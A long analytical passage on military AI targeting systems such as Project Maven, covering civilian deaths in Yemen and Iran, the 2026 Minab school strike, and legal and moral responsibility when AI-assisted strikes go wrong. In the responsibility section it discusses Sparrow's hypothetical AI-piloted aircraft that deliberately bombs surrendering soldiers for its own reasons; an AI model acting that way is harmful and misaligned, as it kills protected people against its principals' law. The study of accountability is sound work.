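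Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said Project Maven had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally, and in January 2025 it sent his family a condolence letter that didn't describe the strike. His brother says the family received no compensation from the United States.

When Airwars and The Independent asked in 2026 whether AI had caused the mistake, a Central Command spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 Moore had described. If so, the investigation's finding is weak evidence that AI was not used. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, says they have not so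 far examined the technology used to select targets.

Even if Maven did find the target in al-Qaim, it may not have caused al-Rawi's death. Local people told Reuters that armed groups stored large amounts of weapons in the neighbourhood, and American forces said a secondary explosion did some of the damage. The software could have correctly identified an arms depot while staff underestimated what would happen when it blew up, a kind of mistake armies made long before they had AI. Most sources described al-Rawi as a civilian, but one listed him among a militia's dead, so the Airwars incident file includes him only in its highest estimate of civilian deaths.

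The missing record should be easy to create. Frank Whitworth, then director of the agency that produces Maven's vision models, said the agency used AI so routinely that it put a standard label on intelligence products made with it. If staff had copied that label into the record of each strike, Central Command could have answered the question within minutes.

### Two campaigns in Yemen

Yemen looks like a better test, because the United States bombed the same enemy there, an armed group allied with Iran called the Houthis, in two campaigns within about 16 months. Both campaigns were meant to stop Houthi attacks on ships. The first, under President Biden, ended in January 2025. The second, Operation Rough Rider, lasted from 15 March to 6 May 2025 under President Trump.

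The Yemen Data Project, which records air strikes in the country, found that the second campaign killed far more civilians in 53 days than the first had in a year. Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026), based partly on site visits and 59 interviews, found an even larger difference:

| Source | Civilians killed in the first campaign | Civilians killed in Rough Rider |
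|---|---|---|
| Yemen Data Project | 21 | At least 238 |
| Mwatana for Human Rights | 5 | 208 |
| Airwars | No separate figure | At least 258 |
| Pentagon | No separate figure | 153, with 15 incidents still under assessment |

The increase in deaths per strike is harder to establish. The Yemen Data Project counts 339 American strikes in Rough Rider, and the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives a figure of 930 for the first campaign. These totals can't measure the same thing, because the Yemen Data Project found fewer strikes in the first campaign than in the second. Combining them with the Yemen Data Project's death counts would therefore give a misleading 31-fold increase in deaths per strike. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told the newspaper that Trump launched two to three times as many strikes as Biden. On his estimate, deaths per strike were about four to six times higher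 in the second campaign by the Yemen Data Project's count of deaths, and 14 to 21 times higher by Mwatana's.

So strikes almost certainly became deadlier, and it would be easy to write a headline blaming AI. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that the military used AI to identify targets in Yemen. But if it used AI in both campaigns, as seems likely given what Moore said about Maven in early 2024, then AI alone doesn't explain the difference. Several other things changed or may have changed:

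- **Targets.** One strike on the fuel port of Ras Isa killed 80 civilians by the Pentagon's count and 84 by the Yemen Data Project's. Another killed 68 at a detention centre for migrants in Saada. Nobody needs software to find a port, so the important decision at Ras Isa was whether to attack it.
- **Orders.** Commanders may have had looser rules for approving strikes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has vowed to focus on "lethality" instead of "tepid legality", according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). But he said this only after the campaign had ended, so it is weak evidence about the orders in force at the time.
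- **Staffing.** The Pentagon was dismantling its civilian-harm programme, and one command had largely given up its specialists by March 2025, the month the campaign began.
- **Weapons.** A shorter, more intense campaign may have used a different mix of aircraft and bombs, which would change the number of bystanders killed even if the targets had been the same.

The attacks on Ras Isa and Saada account for almost all the deaths the Pentagon has accepted. The decisions to launch them explain much of the increase over the first campaign, but not all of it, because without them the Yemen Data Project's count would still be roughly 86, four times the first campaign's total. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) calls for investigations of both attacks as possible war crimes.

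The official assessments can't separate these causes. According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, investigators didn't visit any of the three sites where they confirmed deaths or interview witnesses there, because the area was contested. One stated purpose of such assessments is to identify the causes of harm, but the report doesn't mention AI. Its figures for Saada are also inconsistent. The table lists 68 dead and 47 injured, while the text reverses the two numbers.

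American operations killed nearly 500 civilians in 2017, the year Project Maven began, and one in 2023, according to Pentagon figures reported by CBS News. Maven spread through the armed forces in those years, but the United States also left Afghanistan, so the software should not be credited with the whole decline.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, and Israel struck over 750 more, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Airwars conservatively estimates that the two countries hit around 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours, more than the American-led coalition hit in its first six months against Islamic State.

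The group Human Rights Activists in Iran counted at least 1,443 civilians killed by 23 March, including 217 children. Airwars' *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026), which summarises a joint report with that group and the Center for Civilians in Conflict, lists several causes, including mistaken identification, outdated intelligence, poor warnings and the use of explosive weapons in crowded areas. AI could plausibly have contributed to some of these, such as misidentification, but it has much less to do with the effect of using a 2,000-pound bomb in a crowded area.

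Airwars has published figures that allow a rough comparison between campaigns:

| Campaign | Targets struck | Civilians reported killed | Deaths per 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, first month, 2023 | About 14,000, at the rate of the first 23 days | More than 6,000 | About 42 |
| Lebanon, first day of the escalation, September 2024 | 1,600 | At least 271 | About 17 |
| Yemen, Rough Rider, 2025 | More than 1,000 | At least 258 | About 26 |
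| Iran, Israeli campaign, June 2025 | 900 | More than 200 | About 22 |
| Iran, first days, 2026 | About 4,000 | More than 1,100 | About 28 |

Armies choose what to count as a target, and researchers find a larger share of the deaths in some countries than in others, so small differences in the last column mean little. But the same air force, probably with similar software, killed about two and a half times as many civilians per target in Gaza as in Lebanon. Airwars lists population density, the type of target, the quality of intelligence and the rules of engagement among the likely reasons for such differences.

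The table also shows why deaths per target aren't enough to judge AI. The rate in Iran in 2026 was only a little higher than in 2025, but the attackers hit more than four times as many targets in a third of the time. If AI made that pace possible, it could have led to many deaths without raising the average number of deaths per target.

### When there are always more targets

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University, think this is a serious danger even if armies obey every rule. The laws of war permit some attacks but never oblige an army to carry them out. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone, sometimes because commanders had moral doubts or thought an attack would do them more harm than good, but often because they couldn't find enough targets.

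Software that finds targets removes this last limit. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. If an attack on each target were expected to kill one civilian, and none of these deaths were excessive for the advantage gained, the human process would lead to 100 civilian deaths a year and the AI system to 18,250. Every attack may have passed the proportionality test, because commanders apply it to one attack at a time.

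Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, had already argued against autonomous weapons that follow the rules better than people do, because people can hold back where the law would let them attack. Their argument about decision-support systems also covers cases where a person makes every decision. An officer may spare one target out of pity or caution but is less likely to spare the fiftieth that day.

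One remedy they consider is a stricter proportionality rule for attacks that use such software. The law could presume an attack unlawful if the expected civilian harm passed a fixed threshold, or allow such attacks only on high-value targets. Shereshevsky accepts that "high-value" would be hard to define, and that a stricter rule might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. Officers might also come to treat any number below the threshold as permission, which is the mistake Dorsey warns about. And an army that can't tell which of its strikes involved AI, as Central Command says it couldn't in al-Rawi's case, couldn't apply the rule.

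### Would the same strikes have happened anyway?

Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical and leaves open whether a country fighting a bitterly hated enemy in a city would destroy much less without the software. There are good reasons to doubt that it would. Saudi Arabia and its allies began bombing Yemen in 2015, two years before Project Maven existed, and carried out 25,054 air raids over the next seven years. According to the Yemen Data Project, three of those raids did more harm to civilians than the American strike on Ras Isa. A government determined to bomb can also lower its standards for what counts as a target. Without Gospel in 2023, Israel might have attacked whole districts on weaker intelligence and killed more people.

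The effect of AI targeting on civilian deaths probably depends on what an army runs out of first. The Israeli air force used to run out of targets in Gaza. Airwars cites reporting by +972 Magazine that attacks on 100 to 200 targets a day had left it with none of military value. Yuval Abraham, the journalist who revealed Lavender, said the military sometimes responded by bombing the same places twice. Bombing a ruin again usually kills fewer people than bombing an occupied house. So even if Israel would have dropped as many bombs without AI, the software may have changed where they fell, and therefore how many people they killed.

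On the first day in Iran, American forces worked through a list of targets that Central Command had built up over a long time. AI may have helped staff to hit a thousand of them in one day instead of three, but many would have been on the list anyway. CSIS thinks the pace then eased because the command was saving its long-range missiles, which cost around $3.5 million each. When missiles are scarce, a longer list doesn't lead to more strikes, and it may help planners to choose better targets. The list may have mattered more later, once American aircraft could fly over much of Iran and drop cheaper bombs.

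Shany and Shereshevsky's argument is therefore strongest for the attacks on junior operatives in Gaza. The army had rarely bombed such people at home before, and staff would have struggled to compile thousands of names by hand during a war. Lavender probably led to many civilian deaths by supplying those names, though this is not proven. The argument is much weaker for the opening strikes on Iran. No public record from any of these campaigns documents a strike that staff called off because AI had warned them about civilians. Such cases may exist, but outsiders would struggle to discover them because a cancelled strike leaves no damage to investigate.

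### The records that would allow an answer

CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* urges governments to ask how AI affects what commanders see and how quickly they act. Armies could answer that, and go some way towards counting the lives saved or lost, if they kept the following records and let independent investigators use them:

- **Origin of the target.** Whether a person or a program first proposed it, with the software version, its score and the data behind it.
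- **Review.** How long each person spent on the target, what they looked at and whether they approved it. Armies need the same record for targets that people proposed, or there is nothing to compare.
- **Expected harm.** The estimate of civilian deaths before the strike, the limit in force that day, and the weapon and time chosen.
- **Strikes that didn't happen.** Every target that staff rejected, postponed or attacked differently, with the reason. Any lives the software saved would appear here.
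- **Deaths.** Findings on who died, with a precise time and place so that investigators can match them to a strike.
- **Supply.** The number of approved targets waiting each day, and the aircraft and munitions available to attack them.

With these records, researchers could compare strikes on targets that software proposed with strikes on targets that people proposed. The strikes compared should share the same week, district, type of target, weapon and casualty limit. If civilians died more often in strikes on the software's targets, the software would be a likely cause, though the difference might also arise because staff used it mainly for difficult cases. Introducing the software in some units before others would help to rule out that explanation.

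That comparison would measure whether AI makes each strike more or less deadly. To test whether it leads to more strikes, researchers could look at days when a large batch of new targets arrived. If attacks increased after each batch while the aircraft, munitions and orders stayed the same, the supply of targets was determining how often the military attacked, as Shany and Shereshevsky fear. If attacks increased only when more bombs or aircraft arrived, many of the same strikes would probably have happened without AI.

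## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but officials have told reporters enough to identify most of the checks that failed.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. In March, Iranian officials spoke of at least 175, according to The New York Times (2026). Iranian state media reported 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*. Amnesty International counted 156, including 120 children (Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*). *UN Finds ‘Reasonable Grounds’ for US War Crimes in Iran*, from the Hezbollah-linked outlet Al-Ahed News, reports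 that the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Bloomberg also gives 123 children. Amnesty's and the UN's counts are probably the closest, since they nearly agree, though both may rest on the same lists of names. The higher figures may include a mix-up, because Military Times gives 168 as the minimum for all the dead, not for the children.

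### What the inquiries have found

On 7 March President Trump said, without giving evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike. The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking beside the school, ProPublica reports. No other country in the war uses Tomahawks. By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The New York Times reported that officers at Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency and had mistaken the school for part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base next door.

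A general from outside Central Command then ran a fuller inquiry and submitted findings in April, but the command has kept them. By early July, nobody had ordered the final review that usually follows a notable strike, in which analysts go through all the imagery and other intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the inquiry was meant to replace that review and was taking longer because the failures went back years. The White House says the United States does not target civilians. Trump has accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake is "possible", but doubts "there can be a conclusive report". The findings were still unreleased in late November, according to Banner and Backbone's *Palantalk*.

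Most of what is known about AI's part comes from a Bloomberg report of September 2026, which cited officials familiar with the unpublished inquiry. The UN mission, which reported the same month, rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had gone astray (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It found that American forces had aimed at the school building without properly checking what it was. The mission thought outdated intelligence was the most likely explanation, but it called the failure reckless and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

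The mission also found that the United States had relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Summaries of Bloomberg's report attribute the strike to an old record and mention no commander. Both accounts could be true, because an officer who believed the building was a naval facility would have had little reason to doubt a report that a commander was inside.

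### An old base and a note from 2019

The school building used to belong to the base. Satellite pictures from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. At some point the watchtowers near the building came down. Someone also painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. Pictures from December 2025 show dozens of people apparently playing in the yard, according to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek summary of CNN's reporting. The school also had a website.

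In 2019 an American intelligence analyst recorded some of the changes to the site, but in a tool with no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. A former defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that once a building is in the database as a possible target, people might not look at the entry again until commanders consider a strike.

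Better software could well have stopped the strike at this point, even without AI. An ordinary link between the two programs would have put the analyst's note on the target's record. More than six years passed between the note and the strike, so a shortage of time doesn't explain this failure.

Testing a random sample of the database would have been less likely to find the school. If auditors had picked 300 entries from a list of 1,000 targets, the sample would have had a 30 percent chance of including it. Even if they had missed the school, they might have found enough other old entries to persuade commanders to recheck the whole list.

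### The warnings that commanders bypassed

According to CNN's sources, the system for developing targets displayed warnings that some Iranian records were years old and needed rechecking. A senior officer had to approve any such site before it could go on the strike list. Senior commanders approved some of these sites anyway, including the school. Two of the three sources said the commanders did so for "expediency".

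*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites unverified. This order is sensible for finding targets, since some of them move, but it is a poor way to check whether a target is still lawful, because a building can become a school without moving.

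If CNN's sources are right, the software issued a warning, and a more sceptical officer could have stopped the strike by refusing approval. More time would have made refusing easier. According to Bloomberg, as summarised by The New Indian Express, the collapse of talks with Iran left staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. But the United States and Israel chose the day the war began, and a building that had stood there since at least 2013 could have been left for a later target list.

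A basic check would not have taken long. Suppose, hypothetically, that 600 of 1,000 targets had old records and that an analyst needed 20 minutes to check each of those records against a recent satellite picture. The checks would take 200 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 25 analysts. The New York Times reports that the two intelligence agencies involved have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with regional commands.

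The system could also have blocked the release of an old target until somebody attached a recent picture. At Minab, an officer's approval was enough to override the warning. Under the stricter rule, someone would have had to find a picture like the one from December 2025, and might have noticed children in the yard and questioned whether the site was a naval facility.

### Many reviewers, one record

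According to Bloomberg, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, and confidence that it was military stayed high throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the warnings CNN described. Perhaps the later reviewers never saw the warnings, or so many records carried them that nobody treated one as a reason to doubt a particular building.

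These reviews were hardly independent checks if everyone relied on the same database entry. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility can ask how many civilians are nearby, but has no particular reason to ask whether the building is a primary school.

A person looking at fresh imagery had a better chance of catching the error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials say that staff normally recheck targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if they notice something odd, ask for vision software to compare new pictures with old ones. It isn't known whether anyone asked for this at Minab. This check depends on a person becoming suspicious first, and someone who sees only the current picture may not realise that a wall is new. Running the comparison on every target before anyone looked would have been a better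 use of the software. A new wall and a playground are easier to spot than a camouflaged tank, so Maven's poor reported accuracy on the battlefield is only weak evidence against this use.

The military also has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

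The civilian-harm staff were the reviewers most likely to ask who was in the building. Bloomberg reported that cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Over five 12-hour days, one person would have had under four minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Ten people sharing the work would have had 36 minutes per target, enough for an internet search that would probably have turned up the school's website. We can't be sure that the full team would have done the search, but the cuts made it far less likely that anyone would.

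### What staff expected of Maven

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on AI and expected the Maven Smart System to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence (summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). If this is accurate, staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of an alert as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Commanders may also have bypassed the warnings partly because they assumed that Maven would flag any serious problem, but no published account confirms this.

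An exercise with planted errors might have revealed this, but a laboratory test of how well Maven recognises vehicles would not have. Testers could have added a dozen outdated entries for bases that were now clinics or schools, then checked whether Maven or the staff removed them. If neither did, the army would have learned about the gap before the war.

The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, puts more of the blame on how the military set up its software. Its *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such platforms let planners choose their datasets, flag old data and ask for newer imagery. On this view, if Maven ran on outdated data, that was a preventable configuration failure.

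Palantir rejects the charge of overreliance. The company told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing shows its software failed. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that "the Bloomberg reporting is wrong" and "the likely cause is human error", but that people should wait for the final investigation (Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*). Palantir could be right that Maven worked as designed even if Bloomberg is right that staff trusted it to do something it wasn't designed to do. Palantir also has an interest in defending software it sells, and officials may prefer to share the blame with the company.

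After the strike, Palantir built AI tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. They resemble the alerts that Lewis and Ilachinski proposed in 2022. The tools suggest that such a check was technically possible, but they don't prove that Maven was at fault in February. No public test shows how many outdated entries they catch. If they catch most, staff may rely on Maven even more and look less carefully for the rest.

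Sankar also said that one person can now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks. If that is roughly true, a small part of the time saved would have been enough to recheck every building on the list.

### How a human can decide and AI can contribute

The first reports mostly cleared AI of blame. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to a common kind of human error. Albergotti, whose sources agreed, argued that AI might have prevented the strike because it can process far more information than analysts can.

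These reports are right that people classified the building, failed to update its record, bypassed the warnings and approved the strike. The building had become a school by about 2016, before Project Maven began, so the original mistake can't have come from Maven. Nothing published shows that AI picked out the school by itself.

AI could still have contributed to the targeting error without malfunctioning, by helping staff prepare more than 1,000 targets in days, which left less time for each, and by giving some of them the impression that a machine was checking the data. In March the officials mainly addressed whether the technology had caused the error, while Bloomberg's later account is about how people worked with it.

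An accident can have several causes, each necessary. If the analyst's note had reached the database, the strike would probably not have happened, however much staff trusted Maven. If staff had trusted Maven less, one of them might have checked the building despite the old record. So even if a person could have stopped the strike, the software may still have contributed to it.

It is harder to say what would have happened without Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Armies can make this mistake without AI. But without Maven, Central Command might have had a shorter list of targets for the first day, and the school might not have been on it.

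Maven's records could help to show how large a part AI played in the strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the military used Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran. The public doesn't know whether Maven moved the school up the list or planners had already chosen the whole base and used Maven only to assign the missiles. AI would have played a larger part in the first case.

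### Ninety-nine good choices

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, said at a Reuters event in September that somebody might have made "99 really good choices and then one bad choice". Mother Jones' *Palantir’s co-founder thinks we should be less judgmental* (2026) reports that he also suggested Iran might have disguised the site to look like a target. The UN mission found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use.

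One bad choice in a hundred would be an alarming rate for this campaign, because it would mean ten mistakes among the 1,000 targets on the first day. But we can't tell from the Minab strike whether the true rate was higher or lower. Reporters investigated it because so many children died, and they might never have heard about a missile that hit a disused warehouse because of an equally old record.

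A single strike also can't show whether AI reduces or increases deaths overall. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have some terrible accidents but may still be safer than human drivers. To make that argument for Maven, researchers would need to know how many mistaken strikes it had prevented. The Minab strike doesn't prove that the staffing cuts caused the deaths either, because nobody knows what the nine absent staff would have noticed.

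The Minab strike shows that a target can be unsound even when analysts, lawyers and commanders have all approved it. It also gives the Pentagon a specific fault to look for elsewhere. Investigators could take a random sample of 300 fixed sites from the first day's list and compare each record with satellite pictures taken shortly before the war. If they found three more schools or clinics, Minab would look much less like an isolated mistake.

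## Who is responsible when an AI-assisted attack is wrong?

Analysts, lawyers and commanders all had a part in the decision to strike the Minab school, and the Pentagon has yet to say publicly who was at fault. Large organisations struggled to assign blame for shared decisions long before AI. Some philosophers think AI makes this problem worse, because there could be nobody it would be fair to blame. They call this the responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

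### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft, flown by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The AI understood the situation and had a reason to bomb them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, so the attack was not a malfunction. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge when the pilot is an AI.

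The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience will eventually do things they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those things to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander chose to send the aircraft but did not choose to bomb those soldiers. The more the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for those choices.

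The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. Sparrow thinks punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that other people would take seriously, and that no foreseeable machine could suffer like that. If one could, its army would have to care about losing it as much as about losing a soldier, so there would be little point in sending it in a soldier's place.

Sparrow thinks this is a reason not to use such weapons at all. He argues that the least we owe our enemies is that somebody can answer for their deaths, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but thinks it wrong to use a weapon when this is the typical result. If an army declared the commander responsible anyway, it would sometimes punish officers for things they couldn't control.

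Sparrow's aircraft is very different from a program that draws yellow boxes on a video, and he accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were more like long-range artillery. But he describes a fighter pilot who sees other aircraft as icons that software has marked friend or foe. A pilot who fires on a wrongly marked aircraft decided to fire but didn't decide that the aircraft was hostile. Officers who approve targets from a decision-support system are in much the same position.

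### Accepted risk, shared blame and the state

One reply is that commanders are responsible because they knowingly accept a risk when they use a weapon, as gunners do when they fire shells that may land in the wrong place. Sparrow answers that shells don't choose targets. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to be blamed.

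The comparison supports his critics at least as much as it supports him. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them in fighting. The court held him responsible for sending them to war, whatever each child did there. A commander could likewise be held responsible for using a weapon when there was good reason to think it unpredictable.

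Responsibility is harder to assign when a sensible decision turns out badly. Suppose a commander uses well-tested software within its approved limits, and it makes a mistake, as its certificate allows in one case in 1,000. The commander has done nothing wrong. But an official decided that this error rate was acceptable, and can be asked to defend it to the victims' relatives. The official could explain why the army accepted some mistakes, but perhaps not why the software made this one.

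Responsibility can also be shared. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command offers a solution to Sparrow's problem. This is a good alternative to looking for a single culprit, since one officer may have bought a bad system, another may have skipped the training, and a third may have approved the strike. However, an inquiry might find many small, forgivable mistakes and punish nobody. To prevent this, armies have to assign duties beforehand. If one named person at Minab had been responsible for getting analysts' notes into the target database, investigators would know whom to ask about the missing note.

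A third reply is that the state is liable whatever tools its forces use. This can get the victims' families compensation, but they may want more than that. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) divides the responsibility gap into four: nobody is to blame, nobody can explain the decision to others, public institutions give citizens no explanation, or nobody was aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. Compensation alone doesn't necessarily close any of these gaps. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the *Vincennes* shot down their airliner, without accepting legal liability.

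These replies are fairly convincing for the systems armies use now, because people still choose the software, its settings and the pace of work. They are less convincing for the language-model agents that worry Davidovic, because those agents make more of the choices themselves.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people usually find somebody to blame, often the person who was nearest. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) borrows a term from car design. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

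Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generators, so operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Early headlines blamed human error, but the operators had been acting on wrong information when they made their mistakes.

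The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is closer to the problem with targeting software. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot handed over control, and the confused pilots stalled the plane. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had worked correctly, and only the pilots could have failed.

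An army could put an officer in the same position by certifying a targeting program as "advice only". Any wrong strike would then count as the officer's mistake. Villar calls the approver's contribution a "nominal input" when the software supplies a finished target without the context needed to judge whether an attack is lawful.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software fault. The machine wrongly indicated that it hadn't delivered a dose, so technicians gave another. By the time the public learned of this, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish thinks crumple zones form most easily in the first days after a highly publicised accident. Military cases differ because secrecy can hide both the officer and the software,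 so that nobody takes the blame.

An officer can also blame the software for their own decision, which *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls "moral outsourcing". To distinguish such an officer from one who is being made a scapegoat, an inquiry could ask whether the officer had the time, information and authority to refuse the strike. An officer who had all three and still approved it shouldn't be able to blame the software.

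### Thirty seconds at the end of a shift

Suppose a captain is 11 hours into a 12-hour shift when a lorry behind a bakery appears on the screen. The lorry is carrying a drainage pipe, but the software labels it a rocket launcher, with a score of 91 percent. The picture was taken from directly above three hours earlier, and the screen doesn't show its age. The captain approves the strike after 30 seconds, and the missile kills nine people.

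The manufacturer warns in its manual that the model confuses pipes with launch tubes in aerial images. The captain's colonel expects 600 decisions a shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each if no one takes a break, and gets a weekly report showing that staff reject almost nothing. There are four main legal routes to holding someone responsible.

#### State responsibility

States are responsible for what their armed forces do. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is true whoever or whatever carried out the action, however much of the work software did. The state can be responsible even if nobody proves that the captain meant to kill civilians. If a second drone was available and the launcher threatened nobody at that moment, the state probably broke its duty to take feasible precautions.

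On paper, this is the strongest of the four claims, but it might never reach a court. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) notes that it can be hard to tell a breach of the law from an accident. Usually an injured state has to bring the claim, and an international court can hear it only if both states have accepted the court's jurisdiction.

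#### Individual criminal liability

To convict the captain of a war crime, prosecutors would have to prove what the captain was thinking. They would have little trouble convicting someone who meant to hit civilians or was practically certain of doing so. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and negligence means failing to see a risk that a careful person would have seen.

Under Additional Protocol I, an unlawful attack must be "wilful" to be a war crime. The International Committee of the Red Cross and international tribunals take this to include recklessness but not negligence. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires "intent and knowledge", which many scholars think excludes recklessness too. The United States, Israel and Russia haven't joined that court.

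The captain believed the lorry was a launcher. If the captain never read the warning about pipes, this looks like negligence, which most armies would handle through discipline. If the captain read it, noticed the angle of the picture and approved the strike anyway, prosecutors could argue recklessness. Marta Bo, writing about Minab for the Asser Institute, argues that failing to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself, but that a gross failure to check a target can be evidence of recklessness or intent.

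Bo and colleagues also point out that automation bias could keep users from noticing a risk, so the more blindly an officer trusts the software, the harder it is to prove that the officer knowingly took a risk. The problem also arises without AI. After the 2015 attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, the American military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, saying the attack wasn't a war crime because it was unintentional.

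#### Command responsibility

A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. If a subordinate was only careless, however, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Software can't form the intent that a crime requires, although some lawyers would treat an autonomous weapon as the subordinate.

Prosecutors also have to show what the colonel knew. The Rome Statute covers military commanders who "should have known" about the crimes. The appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal set a stricter test in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Croat general. They rejected negligence as a basis for guilt and required that a commander have information that would put him on notice of crimes. The colonel's weekly report gave notice of poor checking, which isn't the same as notice of crimes.

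The colonel's own order may be a better basis for a charge. If the colonel knew that the list contained many civilian vehicles and that nobody could check each one in 72 seconds, prosecutors could argue that the order was reckless.

#### Product and contractor liability

The company warned its customer about pipes, which helps its defence. If it had hidden bad test results, the government could sue it, but the bakery's customers would have much less chance of suing successfully. The families of passengers on the Iranian airliner sued the American government and the companies that helped build the *Vincennes*'s combat system. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992, largely because American law bars claims arising from combat.

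Prosecutors might charge developers with helping to commit a war crime, but Bo and colleagues describe this as a new question. They also note that a private company's conduct doesn't normally count as the state's unless the company acted under the state's instructions or control. The state would still be responsible if it had failed to review the software properly.

The most likely result is therefore a reprimand for the captain and nothing for the colonel or the company. That would be a moral crumple zone, even though the captain was careless. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would be liable for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons without a court having to find an individual guilty. This would help the families, but someone would still have to investigate why the colonel set that pace.

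### What a decision log has to record

Each of these routes depends on evidence that may be gone within days. A decision log would need to preserve at least the following:

| Entry | What investigators could learn about the captain's decision |
|---|---|
| Data shown, and their age | That the captain saw only a three-hour-old view from above, and couldn't see its age |
| Model version and settings | Whether this was the version the army had tested, and who chose the score needed for a label |
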